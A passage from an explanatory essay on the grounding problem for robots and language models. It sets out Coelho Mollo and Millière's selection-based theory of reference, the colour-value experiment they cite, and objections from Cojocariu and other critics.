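They argue that only referential grounding escapes the circle of dictionary definitions, because the other four kinds of grounding connect one representation with another. Those four include Harnad's own solution, which ties words to sensory representations. If the Michigan arm links "red" to the reading (200, 40, 40), something still has to make that reading refer to the cube.

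According to some theories of mental content, a state gets its meaning from two things. The first is a causal link through which the state carries information about something in the world, as smoke carries information about fire. The second is a history of selection, in which evolution, learning or training kept the state because it carried that information. This history makes mistakes possible. Cells in the visual cortex evolved to detect edges, so their response is mistaken when there is no edge, as in some optical illusions.

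A taught robot seems to satisfy both conditions fairly easily. Light from the cube causes the reading, and the teacher's corrections keep the categories that sort cubes properly and change those that don't. When the arm calls an orange block red, it makes a real mistake, because teaching gave the category the function of picking out red things. Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory therefore leads to the opposite conclusion from Steels's. On their theory, a person can arrange the lessons as long as the lessons shape the category in the right way.

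Coelho Mollo and Millière make the more surprising claim that a text-only language model can also satisfy the conditions. What people write depends on what they see and do, so text carries indirect information about the world. They point out that most of us know about quarks and ancient cities only in this way. The selection comes mainly from fine-tuning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for helpful and accurate answers. Accuracy depends on how the world is, so fine-tuning favours internal states that track the world. They also argue, more tentatively, that predicting text may sometimes be enough. Networks trained only to predict legal moves in a board game learned to track the position on the board, and that record affected which moves they produced.

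Some of their evidence, in the 2023 version, is an experiment by Patel and Pavlick, who showed GPT-3 a few colour words with their red, green and blue values and then asked for the values of others. It did well, although it had learned from text alone, which is striking to anyone who thinks of colour as something that has to be seen. The result shows that the way people write about colours reflects how the colours are arranged relative to one another. But the researchers supplied the examples that tied this arrangement to the values, and a model that gives the right numbers for "cyan" still needs a camera to find a cyan cup.

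On this view, a body isn't enough either. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does. A network that learned to predict such recordings from millions of people would have as much sensorimotor grounding as anyone could want, but it would never have interacted with the world. Similarly, a language model doesn't gain a new ability to refer to things when it is attached to a robot arm and used to turn requests into commands.

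### What critics answer

*The Vector Grounding Problem* appeared in its final form in February 2026, and the argument has continued since. Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, published in 2026 in a journal volume dated 2023, objects to that paper's use of selection. The theory works well for a frog. A frog whose fly detector responds to shadows goes hungry, so over many generations the surviving frogs are those whose detectors respond to flies. A language model doesn't need food to survive, but human raters prefer some of its answers to others, and Cojocariu argues that the model therefore borrows its connection to the world from the raters.

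Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that complete dependence on other people's contact with the world is a substantial difference from the biological case, but they deny that it prevents reference. I'm inclined to agree that it doesn't, because a history of selection can run through other people, as it does whenever someone learns from a teacher. Still, the objection shows how thin this kind of meaning may be. It also applies to taught robots, since a robot that fetches the wrong block is only told "no".

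Cojocariu thinks that grounding belongs to living things and comes before language. A cat tracking a mouse knows what it is tracking without any words, and a child knows cats before learning what to call them. The word then attaches to something the child already knows. On this view, neither the colour game nor a lesson with foam blocks could ground anything, because the blocks don't matter to the robot. Steels makes a similar point about Monica's bus, but Cojocariu draws a much more pessimistic conclusion.

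Other critics think the theory is too permissive. In a comment on the summary, Wojciech Kryszak notes that engineers also tune simple automatic controllers until their internal states guide successful behaviour, and asks what the difference is. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that a well-tuned controller represents something very simple, since they don't claim that having content amounts to having a mind. But *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what a system gains from referential grounding if it isn't evidence of understanding. One answer is that grounding lets us say a robot got something wrong, not just that we dislike what it did. That is useful, but much less than people usually hope for when they ask whether a machine means what it says.

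Robots have also changed since the first version of the paper, and Coelho Mollo and Millière now find the most interesting cases in vision-language-action models such as Gemini Robotics, which are trained on images, language and recorded movements. At least some of these models' internal states survive training because they help the robot choose actions that have the intended effect, which makes them closer to the frog example. They add that such states need not match human concepts at all.

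In the *LangForce* experiment, a robot model trained without instructions did nearly as well as it did when trained with them. Training of that kind strongly favours keeping states that track where the mug is, but does little to preserve a state that connects the word "red" with red things. By Coelho Mollo and Millière's own conditions, such a robot could represent the mug well while having only whatever grasp of "red" it retained from the captions.
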